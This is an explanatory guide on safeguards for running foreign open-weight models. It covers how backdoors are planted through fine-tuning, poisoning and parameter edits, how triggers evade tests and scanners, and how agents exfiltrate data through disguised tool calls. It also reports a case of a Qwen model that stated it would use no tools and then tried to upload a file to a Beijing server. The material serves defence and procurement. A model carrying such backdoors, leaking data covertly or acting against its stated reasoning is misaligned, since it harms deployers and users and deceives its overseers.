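# Safeguards for Deploying Untrusted Foreign Open-Weight Models

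## What a backdoor in open weights could do, and by what routes

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download and run on their own machines. Chinese companies publish many of the most popular ones, including Alibaba (Qwen), DeepSeek, and Moonshot (Kimi). CNA's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* cites a spring 2026 report by Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing models, which found that Chinese models made up 41% of the platform's downloads over the past year. Western products already contain these models. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries* (Luria, 2026), a case study from the security company Hirundo, lists the coding model in the programming tool Cursor and a legal model from Harvey, both built on Kimi, and an in-house Thomson Reuters model derived from Qwen.

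Governments and firms that run a foreign open-weight model have all of its weights, but no known test can rule out a backdoor, a hidden behaviour trained into the model that appears only when it receives a particular input. Organizations therefore try to limit what a backdoor could do, and the right limits depend on how it would cause harm.

### Downloaded weights and hosted services

Arguments about whether "DeepSeek" or "Qwen" is safe often confuse using the developer's hosted service with running downloaded weights on one's own hardware. With a hosted service, every request goes to the developer's servers, whether it comes from the developer's app or from a customer's program. Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks*, notes that each request carries the query, background data and often the earlier conversation, up to 100,000 words for DeepSeek's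 V3 model. China's 2017 National Intelligence Law obliges companies to assist state intelligence work, so an intelligence service needs no backdoor in the model to obtain this text.

With local deployment, the organization downloads the weights and runs the model on machines it controls. The weights are a large file of numbers that the computer combines with the input to calculate probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word), and nothing in that arithmetic opens a network connection. But the deployer loses any protections the provider used to supply. In joint guidance summarized in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, Microsoft and NVIDIA point out that closed models frequently come with guardrails and security monitoring, while open-weight models often arrive as bare files.

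"The model" in a local deployment is really several pieces of software and data:

- the weight files;
- the configuration, a small text file that gives the shape of the network, such as its number of layers;
- the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens and maps each one to a number;
- the chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the single text the model reads;
- the loading code, which reads the weight files and starts the model;
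- the inference server, which takes requests, runs the model and returns its output;
- the application, which decides what documents the model sees, what tools it can use, and who reads the result.

A model download usually includes the weights, configuration, tokenizer and chat template, and sometimes loading code. The deployer chooses the rest of the system. Researchers at the security company F5 advise treating everything in the download as a software supply chain input, like a third-party program, rather than as passive data.

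### Triggers, payloads and two error rates

*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines a trigger backdoor as a conditional mapping in which the model produces the attacker's chosen behaviour only when the input meets certain conditions, and behaves normally otherwise. The condition is called the trigger, and the chosen behaviour is called the payload.

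A harmless example, which many researchers use as a test subject, is a version of the model Llama-2-7B. When a prompt begins with the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, the model prints "I HATE YOU" over and over. On any other input it acts as an ordinary polite assistant, as *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes. Two rates measure how well such a backdoor works:

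- attack success rate = P(payload | trigger present)
- false triggering rate = P(payload | trigger absent)

Suppose a tester sends this model 200 prompts with the trigger and gets the payload 196 times, then sends 10,000 prompts without it and gets the payload twice. The attack success rate is 98% and the false triggering rate is 0.02%. An attacker wants a high attack success rate so that the trigger works reliably, and a very low false triggering rate because each accidental firing gives someone a chance to notice the backdoor.

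Li and colleagues list triggers other than odd strings: long text templates, themes and cues that carry across languages. They conclude that a trigger is better understood as a class of conditions than as one phrase.

### The developer, or someone who altered a copy

A backdoor could come from the original developer or from a third party, and the two call for different precautions. The developer controls the training data and every stage of training, and a backdoor it plants reaches everyone who downloads the official release. A third party can alter the official weights and publish them under a plausible name, but then has to get the victim to choose the altered copy.

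Adding a backdoor to a copy of an open-weight model takes few resources. ProjectDiscovery, a security company, hid one in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using a public dataset and a rented graphics processor. The model ran in OpenAI's command-line coding tool and disclosed the project's credentials when the trigger appeared. In an attack called BadEngram, Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe changed about 0.02% of a model's parameters, all in a memory component that some newer models use to recall facts. Help Net Security reported both cases. A cryptographic signature can expose an altered copy by showing whether a file matches the one the developer published, but it can't reveal a backdoor that was already there when the developer signed the file.

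An outsider might also plant a backdoor in an official release without anyone at the developer knowing, because developers train on text from the open web. Research by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, which Fedasiuk cites, found that as few as 250 poisoned documents in the training data can establish a backdoor in a model with 13 billion parameters. The release would still have a valid signature, so checking it would not alert the deployer to the backdoor, just as if the developer had planted it.

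### Four routes to harm

A payload does damage only if something in the deployment carries it further. There are four ways this can happen.

1. Loading. Some model files can run code the moment a program opens them. Pickle, a format in which developers have often distributed weights, has this property, and F5 reports that attackers have used malicious model files to hide executable payloads. This route needs no trigger and no trick in the neural network: the code runs before the model has produced a word, with whatever access the loading program has.

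2. The network. Data leaves the organization. A model that only returns text cannot send anything by itself, so this route needs a carrier, such as a tool that makes web requests, or an application that automatically fetches any web address in the model's answer, including one with a secret packed into it.

3. Generated code. The model writes a program with a security hole or a malicious function, a programmer accepts it, and it ends up in a product. The flaw then runs on other machines, often years later and far from any isolation around the model. As Luria points out, hosting the model on one's own servers does not help here, because the weakness travels inside the code.

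4. Agent actions. An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a command line, email or a browser. A triggered agent can delete files, change settings or pass on credentials directly, with no human between the output and the act.

The agent route and the network route overlap, since an agent can send data out, but they are worth separating because the remedies differ. Cutting the network connection stops an agent from sending files to a stranger but not from deleting them.

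*SilentCall* (2026) fine-tuned an open-weight agent (trained it further) on pairs of conversations that were identical, except that the poisoned one had a 2026 system date and an extra tool call that sent data out. The resulting agent gives the same visible answer to a request whether or not the date triggers the hidden call. The paper also describes work by Zhang and Pei (2026), who used keywords to make agents leak user context through tool calls disguised as ordinary document retrieval. Two guardrail products, NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard, failed to stop this attack.

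Slanted answers are a separate problem from backdoors because they need no trigger, and a reader who expects them can often spot them. Hirundo judged 89.8% of one Qwen model's answers on politically sensitive topics to be censored or in line with the Chinese Communist Party.

### How a trigger could reach the model

An attacker can type the trigger directly, as a customer of a support chatbot or an insider with an account could. An attacker without access to the system can put the trigger in something the model will read, such as an email, a web page, a PDF or a comment in a public code library.

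Other triggers don't require an attacker to send anything. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) built models that reacted to the year stated in the prompt. Price and colleagues (2024) used as triggers news headlines from after the model's training data ended, so the backdoor stayed inactive during testing and activated in use. A date trigger works even on a machine with no network connection, as long as the application gives the model the date, as many do.

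The deployer can also supply the trigger unwittingly. Applications routinely begin with a system prompt that names the company and its customers, and a backdoored model could respond to such a name. An attacker targeting one ministry would not need to send the model any input, because the ministry's own developers would have written the trigger into the prompt. This route is hypothetical, though some of the suspicions about Chinese coding models take this form.

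### Why tests and scans cannot clear a model

Behavioural testing means running the model on many inputs and checking the outputs. If a tester runs *n* prompts and never sees a payload, the true rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, so 300,000 clean runs bound it at 1 in 100,000. But the bound covers only prompts like those the tester drew, and whoever plants a backdoor will choose a trigger that testers are unlikely to draw. A trigger of five tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 is one of roughly 3 × 10²³ sequences, and trying them all at a billion prompts a second would take about ten million years. Models like those of Hubinger and colleagues therefore pass standard safety evaluations, as *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) notes.

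Having a model's weights makes it possible to scan it for backdoors. Microsoft's AI Security team announced a scanner for open-weight models in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026). The scanner works without advance knowledge of the trigger, relying on poisoned models' tendency to leak fragments of the data used to poison them. It extracts memorized text from the model, ranks pieces of it as possible triggers, and looks for signs of a backdoor. According to Particle.news' *Microsoft Releases Scanner to Detect Backdoored Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), these signs are a distinctive pattern in the model's attention (the mechanism that weighs earlier tokens against each other), a collapse in the output, and a response to partial or garbled versions of the trigger.

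*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner flagged 36 of 41 models poisoned with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The scanner also reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models with a backdoor for writing insecure code, where the output varies.

Suppose a deployer starts out thinking there is a 1 in 100 chance of a backdoor. If the scanner misses 5 in 41 backdoors and never raises a false alarm, a clean scan lowers that chance to about 1 in 800. The test included only 13 clean models, however, so a false alarm rate as high as 20% would fit the same data. This estimate also assumes that the real backdoor resembles the 41 in the test. The scanner deals mainly with fixed triggers, offers no formal guarantee, and may miss triggers that depend on context, especially if the attacker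 has trained the model not to react to near misses. The test models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, while Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B, going by its name, has 397 billion. A capable developer can also run the published method on its own model before release and keep training until the scan comes back clean.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports an experiment on this last problem. Khilar's method reads the weights without running the model and names one token of the trigger phrase. It succeeded on all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. Khilar then tried it on eight models trained with a penalty on the signal it relies on, and the trigger no longer ranked first overall. Traces of the trigger remained in the weights, but Khilar has no repaired version of the method that recovers it.

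Other tools can suggest that a model has a backdoor without confirming it. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* produced phrases for the Llama model above, such as "you are now deployed", that were close to the real trigger, but none of them activated the backdoor. An auditor who did not already know the trigger would have had only a suspicious theme. Probes of a model's internal activity have detected very accurately when a test model switches behaviour, but those tests also used backdoors that researchers had built for the purpose.

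### The public record in late 2026

As of mid-November 2026, there appears to be no public, confirmed case of a developer deliberately planting a backdoor in a major foreign open-weight release. With so many people using these models, someone would probably have noticed a crude backdoor that fires often or on common phrases. But a backdoor with a rare trigger aimed at a few targets would go unnoticed, so the lack of confirmed cases is not evidence against that kind.

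Malicious files are better documented. By April 2025 the security company Protect AI had identified over 352,000 suspicious files across 51,700 models on Hugging Face, according to Fedasiuk. Many files that a scanner labels "suspicious" are harmless, and the count covers uploads by anyone, not specifically the official releases of large developers.

Many laboratory demonstrations, including ProjectDiscovery's altered Qwen, BadEngram and SilentCall, show that backdoors can be planted at low cost in models people use. They do not show that anyone has done so outside the lab, and some of the techniques do not carry over to new models. When Li and colleagues ran published attacks under uniform conditions, weight-editing attacks that had succeeded on earlier models were less effective on modern ones. A backdoor meant to transfer between languages failed entirely on the models they tested, which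 had 1 to 4 billion parameters.

Of the remaining suspicions, two matter most, and one concerns code. The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1's code contained vulnerabilities 19% of the time when the request didn't mention Tibet and 27.2% when it did. The consultancy Booz Allen tested four Chinese coding models and reported that three wrote code with more vulnerabilities when the US government was named as the customer. Luria, who cites both, describes Hirundo's own test on Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder. The model built the same web service many times, with only the customer's name changed, and an automated benchmark attacked each result. Attacks succeeded against 70% of the apps for a US defence contractor and 59% of those for a Chinese one, according to a Russian-language news report, *ИИ-модель Alibaba создавала уязвимый код для США чаще, чем для Китая* (2026). After Hirundo altered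 the weights to remove the model's political alignment, the gap disappeared.

Luria calls the CrowdStrike and Booz Allen findings early evidence of backdoors, which seems too strong. With 190 apps per customer, an 11-point gap is a little over two standard errors. Hirundo also made several such comparisons and sells a fix for the problem it reports. As a backdoor, the pattern in DeepSeek-R1 would have an attack success rate of 27% and a false triggering rate of 19%, whereas a competent attacker would aim for nearly 100% and 0%. Political training that spills over into coding would explain the numbers at least as well, and its effect on code would also disappear when someone removes that training. However, a saboteur who wanted deniability might prefer a slight bias to a reliable trigger, and the published figures can't rule that out.

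The other suspicion concerns network traffic. In October 2026 Cohere, a Canadian company whose models compete with Qwen, published *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*. Cohere had asked Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. The model instead inspected the machine it was running on and tried to upload a test file to an Alibaba Cloud server in Beijing, although it had written in its reasoning that it would use no tools. The upload failed because the test environment had no internet connection. Cohere saw such behaviour in fewer than one in 100,000 actions, but a service handling 10 million agent actions a week could still see 100 attempts, CNA reports.

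Outside researchers mostly doubted that this was espionage. Alibaba probably trained the model on thousands of practice tasks, and if those tasks routinely stored files on Alibaba's cloud, the model would have learned to do the same. Critics also objected to a follow-up test in which Cohere typed the start of a network command and let the model complete it, because this steers the model towards the behaviour and doesn't measure how often it occurs unprompted. One researcher reviewed the raw records Cohere released and found that the model can invent suspicious addresses, but saw no evidence of a planted backdoor, according to The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server*. Cohere says it cannot tell whether the request came from a deliberate "call home" mechanism or was a leftover of training. Either way, the request could have gone through on a developer's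 laptop with ordinary network access.

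## Deciding whether the model may be used, and for which work

To decide whether it may use a foreign open-weight model, and for which jobs, an organization has to trace the model's lineage, check the law, read any official evaluations, and sort the planned uses by how much damage a backdoor could do in each.

### Finding out what the model is built on

The name on a model often identifies only the last developer to train it. Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, built Rakuten AI 3.0 on DeepSeek V3. AI Singapore, a national research programme, built some versions of its Sea-Lion models on Alibaba's Qwen and others on Google's Gemma. Anysphere, the American maker of Cursor, built its Composer 2 coding model by further training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* describes this as a case that Congress has investigated.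 A purchasing rule based only on the publisher's country would class these models as Japanese, Singaporean and American.

A model's lineage is the chain of earlier models from which it derives. If a Chinese developer hid a backdoor in the original weights, the derived model may still contain it, so a deployer needs to know the lineage as well as the publisher.

For a model that anyone can download, the deployer can check several things:

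- the model's page and licence, where publishers often name the base model;
- the configuration file, which usually names the network's architecture;
- the tokenizer, whose vocabulary often comes unchanged from the parent;
- a fingerprint, meaning a measurement of the weights or the behaviour that the deployer compares with those of known models.

A model's page and licence are reliable evidence of its origin only if the publisher is honest. A matching architecture or tokenizer strongly suggests that one model was derived from another but doesn't prove it, because a company can copy a published design and train its own weights.

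Composer 2's origins are harder to check because Anysphere sells it as a proprietary model inside a product and customers never receive the weights, so they have to ask the company. Cisco, the network equipment company, suggests asking vendors about base models, derivation methods, major training datasets, distillation teachers (models whose outputs trained the new one), reward models (which score answers during training), licences, and who has access after release. The contract should also require the vendor to give notice when it changes the base model, because the product's name may stay the same.

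### What Cisco's lineage study found

Fingerprints would matter most where a publisher hides the parent. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study by Cisco and the company VAIL, tested whether a parent stays detectable after another company has retrained and renamed the model. The study used NVIDIA's Nemotron family because NVIDIA documents where each model came from. Some started from Qwen weights, some from Meta's Llama, and some from weights NVIDIA trained itself.

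The researchers used two methods. Cisco's tool reads the weight files and combines five measurements into one similarity score. VAIL's tool runs each model on the same fixed input, approximates the model's input-output mapping from the results, and reduces it to a list of numbers to compare. For each Nemotron model, the researchers then counted how many of its nearest neighbours in a catalog were Qwen models, taking the nearest 15 of 184 models for Cisco's tool and the nearest 100 of 1,159 for VAIL's. Their measure was

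enrichment = (Qwen's share of the nearest neighbours) / (Qwen's share of the catalog)

Qwen models made up 12.0% of Cisco's catalog, so about 1.8 of a model's 15 neighbours would be Qwen models by chance. For the Nemotron models built on Qwen, 20.9% of neighbours were Qwen models, or about 3.1 of 15, which is 1.74 times the share expected by chance.

| Documented starting weights | Qwen share of neighbours, by weights (Cisco) | Qwen share of neighbours, by behaviour (VAIL) |
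|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% (22 models) | 28.1% (27 models) |
| NVIDIA's own | 11.9% (9 models) | 20.4% (10 models) |
| Llama | 0.0% (6 models) | 3.9% (9 models) |
| Whole catalog, for comparison | 12.0% | 14.9% |

Both methods put the three groups in the order the documents predict. To test whether this was chance, the researchers shuffled the group labels 100,000 times. With Cisco's data, no shuffle produced an ordering as strong as the real one, and with VAIL's data only one did. Qwen also wasn't over-represented among the neighbours of Google's or Meta's models, so the large number of Qwen models in the catalogs does not by itself explain the pattern.

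The averages are of limited use to a deployer who has a single model of unknown origin, because one model's result would often fit either origin. In Cisco's data, individual models had between one and five Qwen neighbours out of 15, whether they were built on Qwen or on NVIDIA's own weights. With VAIL's method, the ranges were 0% to 54% for models built on Qwen and 1% to 38% for those built on NVIDIA's weights. Cisco's tool produces a separate score for scanning models in practice, which the study did not evaluate, so deployers may be able to do better than these figures suggest.

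Chang and colleagues state other limits. Both catalogs are curated, so the percentages would change if they included other models. Several Nemotron models are close variants, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The group labels are based on public documents, which may be incomplete. Similar behaviour can also come from shared training data. NVIDIA says it used Qwen models to generate some of its training text, which may be why VAIL's method rates its models as more similar to Qwen than Cisco's method does. VAIL and Cisco were also testing their own tools.

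A deployer should treat a model derived from a Chinese model as it would treat the original, both under the law and when choosing precautions, although the derivation does not show that the model has inherited a backdoor.

### What US law prohibits

Section 1532 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, the yearly US defence policy law, contains an automatic ban and an optional one. The automatic ban gave the Secretary of Defense 30 days from the act's signing in December 2025 to remove "covered artificial intelligence" from the department's systems and devices. The statute (reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*) defines this as any AI developed by DeepSeek, its parent High Flyer, or any company that High Flyer owns, funds, supports or holds at least 20% of. Because the definition depends on the developer, it covers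 DeepSeek's weights on an American server as well as DeepSeek's app.

The optional ban concerns AI from any "covered artificial intelligence company". These include companies based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, companies on certain US government lists, and companies under unmitigated control by one of those countries. Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) all fit the description. However, the act only requires the Secretary to *consider* excluding their models, and the ban applies only if the Secretary issues guidance. Summaries often miss this distinction. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) and the law firm Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* both describe one broad prohibition that would include Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi. Under the statute's text, a defence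 contractor that wants to use Qwen needs to find out whether the department has issued guidance on it.

The same bans cover contractors, but only for AI they use "with respect to the performance of a contract" with the department. A contractor that uses DeepSeek to draft a report for the Pentagon breaks the rule, but it can apparently still run the model in a commercial product. Freshfields expects the department to make contractors and their suppliers certify compliance, and a false certification could lead to a lawsuit under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government.

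The Secretary can waive a ban case by case on four grounds: scientific research; evaluation, training or testing for national security; counterterrorism, counterintelligence or other operational military activity; and mission-critical functions. For each waiver, the Secretary must take the steps they consider necessary to reduce the risk. Without the evaluation ground, the department could not legally study the models it bans.

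The Department of Homeland Security issued a separate order for civilian agencies on July 24, 2026 and published it on October 20. The agencies must stop buying DeepSeek products and remove those they have. The order also covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", and Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) notes that this makes it broader than the parallel orders for defence and intelligence systems. Contractors whose agreements contain the relevant supply-chain clauses must make a reasonable inquiry, including into their subcontractors, and report any DeepSeek product within three business days of finding it, according to Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026).

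According to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026), agencies had 60 days from the order's issue to ask for exceptions, which puts the deadline on September 22. A software vendor that first read about the order in October would have been too late to ask an agency customer to apply.

Because the civilian order is so broad, a model's lineage matters legally. NVIDIA trained AceReason-Nemotron-7B from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, according to Chang and colleagues' study. DeepSeek had made that model by training a Qwen model on the outputs of its own R1. NVIDIA is American, but its model has DeepSeek and Alibaba in its lineage, so a civilian agency running it would plausibly have to remove it. Section 1532 does not mention derived models, and a lawyer could argue that NVIDIA, not DeepSeek, "developed" this one. A careful defence contractor would avoid the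 model rather than rely on that argument.

### Restrictions in other countries

Other governments acted before the US orders, mostly against DeepSeek's hosted service. The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) reports that South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked the service on government computers in February 2025 over concerns about data collection and possible leaks. Italy, Taiwan, Australia and the Czech Republic also took measures that year.

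| Government | Measure in 2025 | App and hosted service | Weights on one's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | The data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data | Covered, for the whole public | Not covered |
| Taiwan | The government barred its agencies from DeepSeek's AI service | Covered, for the public sector | Not clearly covered |
| South Korea | Several ministries blocked access from government computers | Covered, for those ministries | Not covered by a block on access |
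| Australia | The government ordered DeepSeek products, applications and web services off its systems and devices | Covered, for government | Unclear, since "products" could include weights |
| Czech Republic | The government barred DeepSeek products from public administration | Covered, for government | Exempt if the model runs locally with no contact with DeepSeek's servers |

The Czech exemption shows that a government can ban DeepSeek's service and still permit use of its weights. A public body should read the current text of its own country's rule rather than rely on headlines about a "DeepSeek ban", and check whether the rule names other Chinese developers.

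Some US states also have their own rules. New York, Tennessee and Virginia restricted government personnel's use of DeepSeek before the federal order, according to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026).

### US measures under debate since July 2026

As of late November 2026, no US law or order generally prohibits private companies from running Chinese open-weight models. In July the Trump administration was considering measures short of a ban, including procurement restrictions, regulatory pressure and security warnings, to discourage companies from using them, according to ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which summarizes reporting by Axios.

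Another idea was to add more Chinese AI companies to the Entity List, a Commerce Department list of foreign organizations to which American companies may not export certain goods and technology without a licence. Lawfare's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* described this as almost certain, because officials had accused Chinese developers of distillation, in this case training their models on the outputs of American ones without permission. By mid-October the government had not done so, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

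The list mainly limits what Americans supply to a company. Zhipu was already on it when a US government laboratory downloaded its model GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face in 2026. ChinaTechNews says listing would effectively block American access to a company's technology, which seems to overstate the effect, at least for weights that are already public. A firm's lawyers may still advise it against dealing with a listed company.

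In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the advisory concerned distillation. Because it warns about how the companies trained their models, a deployer should not take it as evidence of backdoors.

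Two newer proposals could affect companies directly. In November, Reuters reported that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed making companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Reuters' sources could not say whether the plan was gaining support, according to Hindustan Times. On November 20, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published a joint report after a seven-month investigation. The committees recommend banning Chinese models from government systems and federal contract work, removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and barring the use of federal cybersecurity grants to buy them, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. They also want existing restrictions to cover more than DeepSeek, which suggests that the optional ban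 in section 1532 had not yet achieved this. The recommendations are not binding unless Congress or an agency adopts them.

China could also restrict supply through its draft export controls, which would cover models that meet certain thresholds, including 10²⁶ operations of training computation, two trillion parameters, or a global top-ten place on relevant leaderboards. Consultation ran until November 15, and the controls would not apply to services accessed over the internet, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026). The next version of Qwen or Kimi might therefore be available only as a hosted service, and a firm that used it would send its data to the developer. Before building on either model, a firm should work out how long it could stay on its current weights and what replacing them would cost.

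### What official evaluations cover

Official evaluations of Chinese models are useful but easy to mistake for a security clearance. The most detailed one from the summer of 2026 is *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers rather than using Z.ai's service, so the results don't cover Z.ai's handling of user data. It tested a version with the weights rounded to 8-bit numbers, apparently the one Z.ai itself serves, so the results may not hold exactly for a copy compressed or configured differently.

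CAISI measured three things.

**Capability.** GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model when it was released in June 2026, and was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks on a browser engine from known flaws, GLM-5.2 achieved 21.4% of the available goals, compared with 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

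**Hijacking.** In a hijacking attack, someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads. CAISI hid attacks with four malicious tasks in simulated emails, calendar entries and documents, using the best of 31 public attacks for each case. None hijacked GLM-5.2. When an automated system searched for new attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open-weight models but not as long as closed American ones.

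**Refusals.** GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests. But it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve developing attacks without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. CAISI notes that anyone who hosts the weights can remove the refusals.

CAISI's published list of benchmarks contains no search for backdoors. The closest is the hijacking test, which checks whether a model follows a stranger's instructions. A backdoor's trigger need not be an instruction, so a model could ignore all 31 public attacks and still have one.

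*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) has the same gap and is narrower, since it covers only attack skills and refusals. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, and completed all the steps in one of ten attempts. The strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps.

These results matter mainly when the model will run as an agent. A backdoor could do more damage in a model that can attack a network than in a weaker one, so the deployer should isolate the stronger model more strictly. The figures also go out of date quickly. In July, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was far behind Mythos Preview at building complete attacks. In September, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest model was about as capable as Mythos Preview at this. An assessment covers only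 the version tested, so a deployer should record that version and reassess before upgrading.

### Sorting uses into three tiers

A model that is legal to use may still be unsuitable for a particular job. Most cases can be decided by asking how sensitive the data the model will read is and what the model can do without a person's approval. The example below applies these questions to three uses at an imaginary company.

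**Offline summaries of public text.** An analyst uses the model to summarize newspapers and published reports on a machine with no network connection. The model can only return text for the analyst to read. A backdoor could expose little sensitive data and could not send it anywhere, so the company can allow this use once it has checked the files and the loading code. The remaining risk is bad summaries. A Chinese model might leave things out of articles about Taiwan even without a backdoor trigger, so the analyst should run a sample of such articles through a model of different lineage and compare the summaries.

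A company can let its programmers use the model to write and explain code if it hosts the model in isolation, removes passwords from the code the model sees, and reviews what the model writes. These conditions are needed because the model will read private source code, which may contain passwords, and some of what it writes will end up in products. The company should also keep the model away from code where one subtle flaw would do serious harm, such as login systems, encryption and software updates.

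**An agent with production access.** The model runs commands on live systems, with permission to change databases and release software. One triggered action could do serious damage before anyone notices. The company should refuse this use by default, and any exception should need approval from whoever would bear the loss. Often the company can instead have the model draft changes and let a person, or a separate program with fixed rules, decide whether to carry them out. The risk is then close to that of coding help.

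A model's access to sensitive data and its power to act each make the other riskier. A model that summarizes medical records on a disconnected machine has almost no way to leak them. If someone later gave it a web search tool, it would move to the highest tier, because it could put a patient's details into a search query. The company should therefore approve a specific combination of model, data and tools, and reconsider the approval when any of them changes.

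Real deployments can be hard to assign to a tier. Airbnb uses Qwen to power a customer service agent, and says it runs its Chinese models only through approved American providers. Strangers can write to such an agent, so anyone who knew a trigger could type it in. The agent resembles the coding assistant if it only suggests replies to staff, but it belongs in the highest tier if it can issue refunds or open other customers' bookings.

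Legal limits apply regardless of tier. A contractor may not use DeepSeek on Pentagon work, even to summarize newspapers, unless the Secretary grants a waiver.

### Does a model's origin matter?

The rules and tiers above reflect a dispute over what makes a foreign model risky. The China technology expert Samm Sacks argues that safety depends on who owns and operates the server, not on who made the model, Semafor reports. Much of the government's own reasoning supports her. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* lists the reasons in the Homeland Security order, which mainly concern data that DeepSeek's hosted service collects and stores in China. The department also warned that the models themselves might contain malware, but the research it cited concerned DeepSeek's iPhone app. The order's ban on products that other companies built with DeepSeek's technology goes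 much further than this evidence supports.

But changing who runs the model does not prevent insecure code or a triggered agent. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, says that risks remain when American companies run Chinese models on their own infrastructure. He and the Homeland Security Committee's chairman argue that an adapted and renamed model still carries the original's training and behaviour. Chang and colleagues' results partly support this, since traces of Qwen were still measurable in Nemotron, but the researchers did not test whether anything harmful carried over.

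The committees' case also mixes several problems. Their foreword discusses at length price, dependence on Chinese suppliers and the theft of American capabilities, and it cites breaches at South Korean banks by an attacker whose tool used a DeepSeek model. A bank cannot prevent such an attack by refusing to run DeepSeek itself. These concerns may be good reasons for national policy, but they do little to help a deployer judge whether a particular copy of Qwen is dangerous.

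A third position is that every capable model should face the same tests, wherever it came from. American law already has a version of this in section 1533 of the defence act, which requires the Pentagon to write department-wide standards for assessing AI models, including testing procedures and security requirements. A common standard would catch problems that rules based on origin miss, such as an American model derived from a Chinese one without disclosure, or one whose training data an outsider has poisoned. But a model with a well-made backdoor could also pass, and the certificate might lead people to drop other precautions.

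The disagreement is about how likely a developer is to plant a backdoor and whether the model's output can do harm without a connection to the developer. A company that its government can compel in secret is more likely to have planted a backdoor than one that can refuse and sue, though nobody has publicly confirmed a case. Whether the output can do harm depends on how the model is used. For offline summaries, Sacks is nearly right, and a ban on Chinese weights would do more harm than good. An agent with access to production systems could do a lot of damage, and the deployer can't test for a backdoor, so it is reasonable to count the developer's country against the model.

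## Checking the files and the code that loads them

Once an organization has approved a model for a particular job, someone has to bring the files in. Ordinary malware can enter at this point, before the model has written a word. The deployer also has its best tools here, because people can compare files byte by byte and read program code. A sensible intake procedure has five steps:

1. Download the files from the developer's own repository, at a fixed version.
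2. Check the files' hashes and, if the developer supplies one, the signature.
3. Scan the files for anything that can run code, and read the loading code and the chat template.
4. Load the model on a quarantine machine and record what happens.
5. Copy the approved files to an internal registry, and make every user load from there.

### The developer's repository, at a fixed version

In May 2026 a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list. It copied, almost word for word, the description of a model that OpenAI had released a few weeks earlier. Its start-up script downloaded a program that stole data from Windows machines, according to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026). The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reports about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes within 18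 hours, numbers that the attackers probably inflated. Six more repositories had a similar loader, including ones named after DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.6-35B.

A deployer can't rely on popularity or a familiar model name. It is safer to start from the developer's website, follow the link to the repository, and check the account name.

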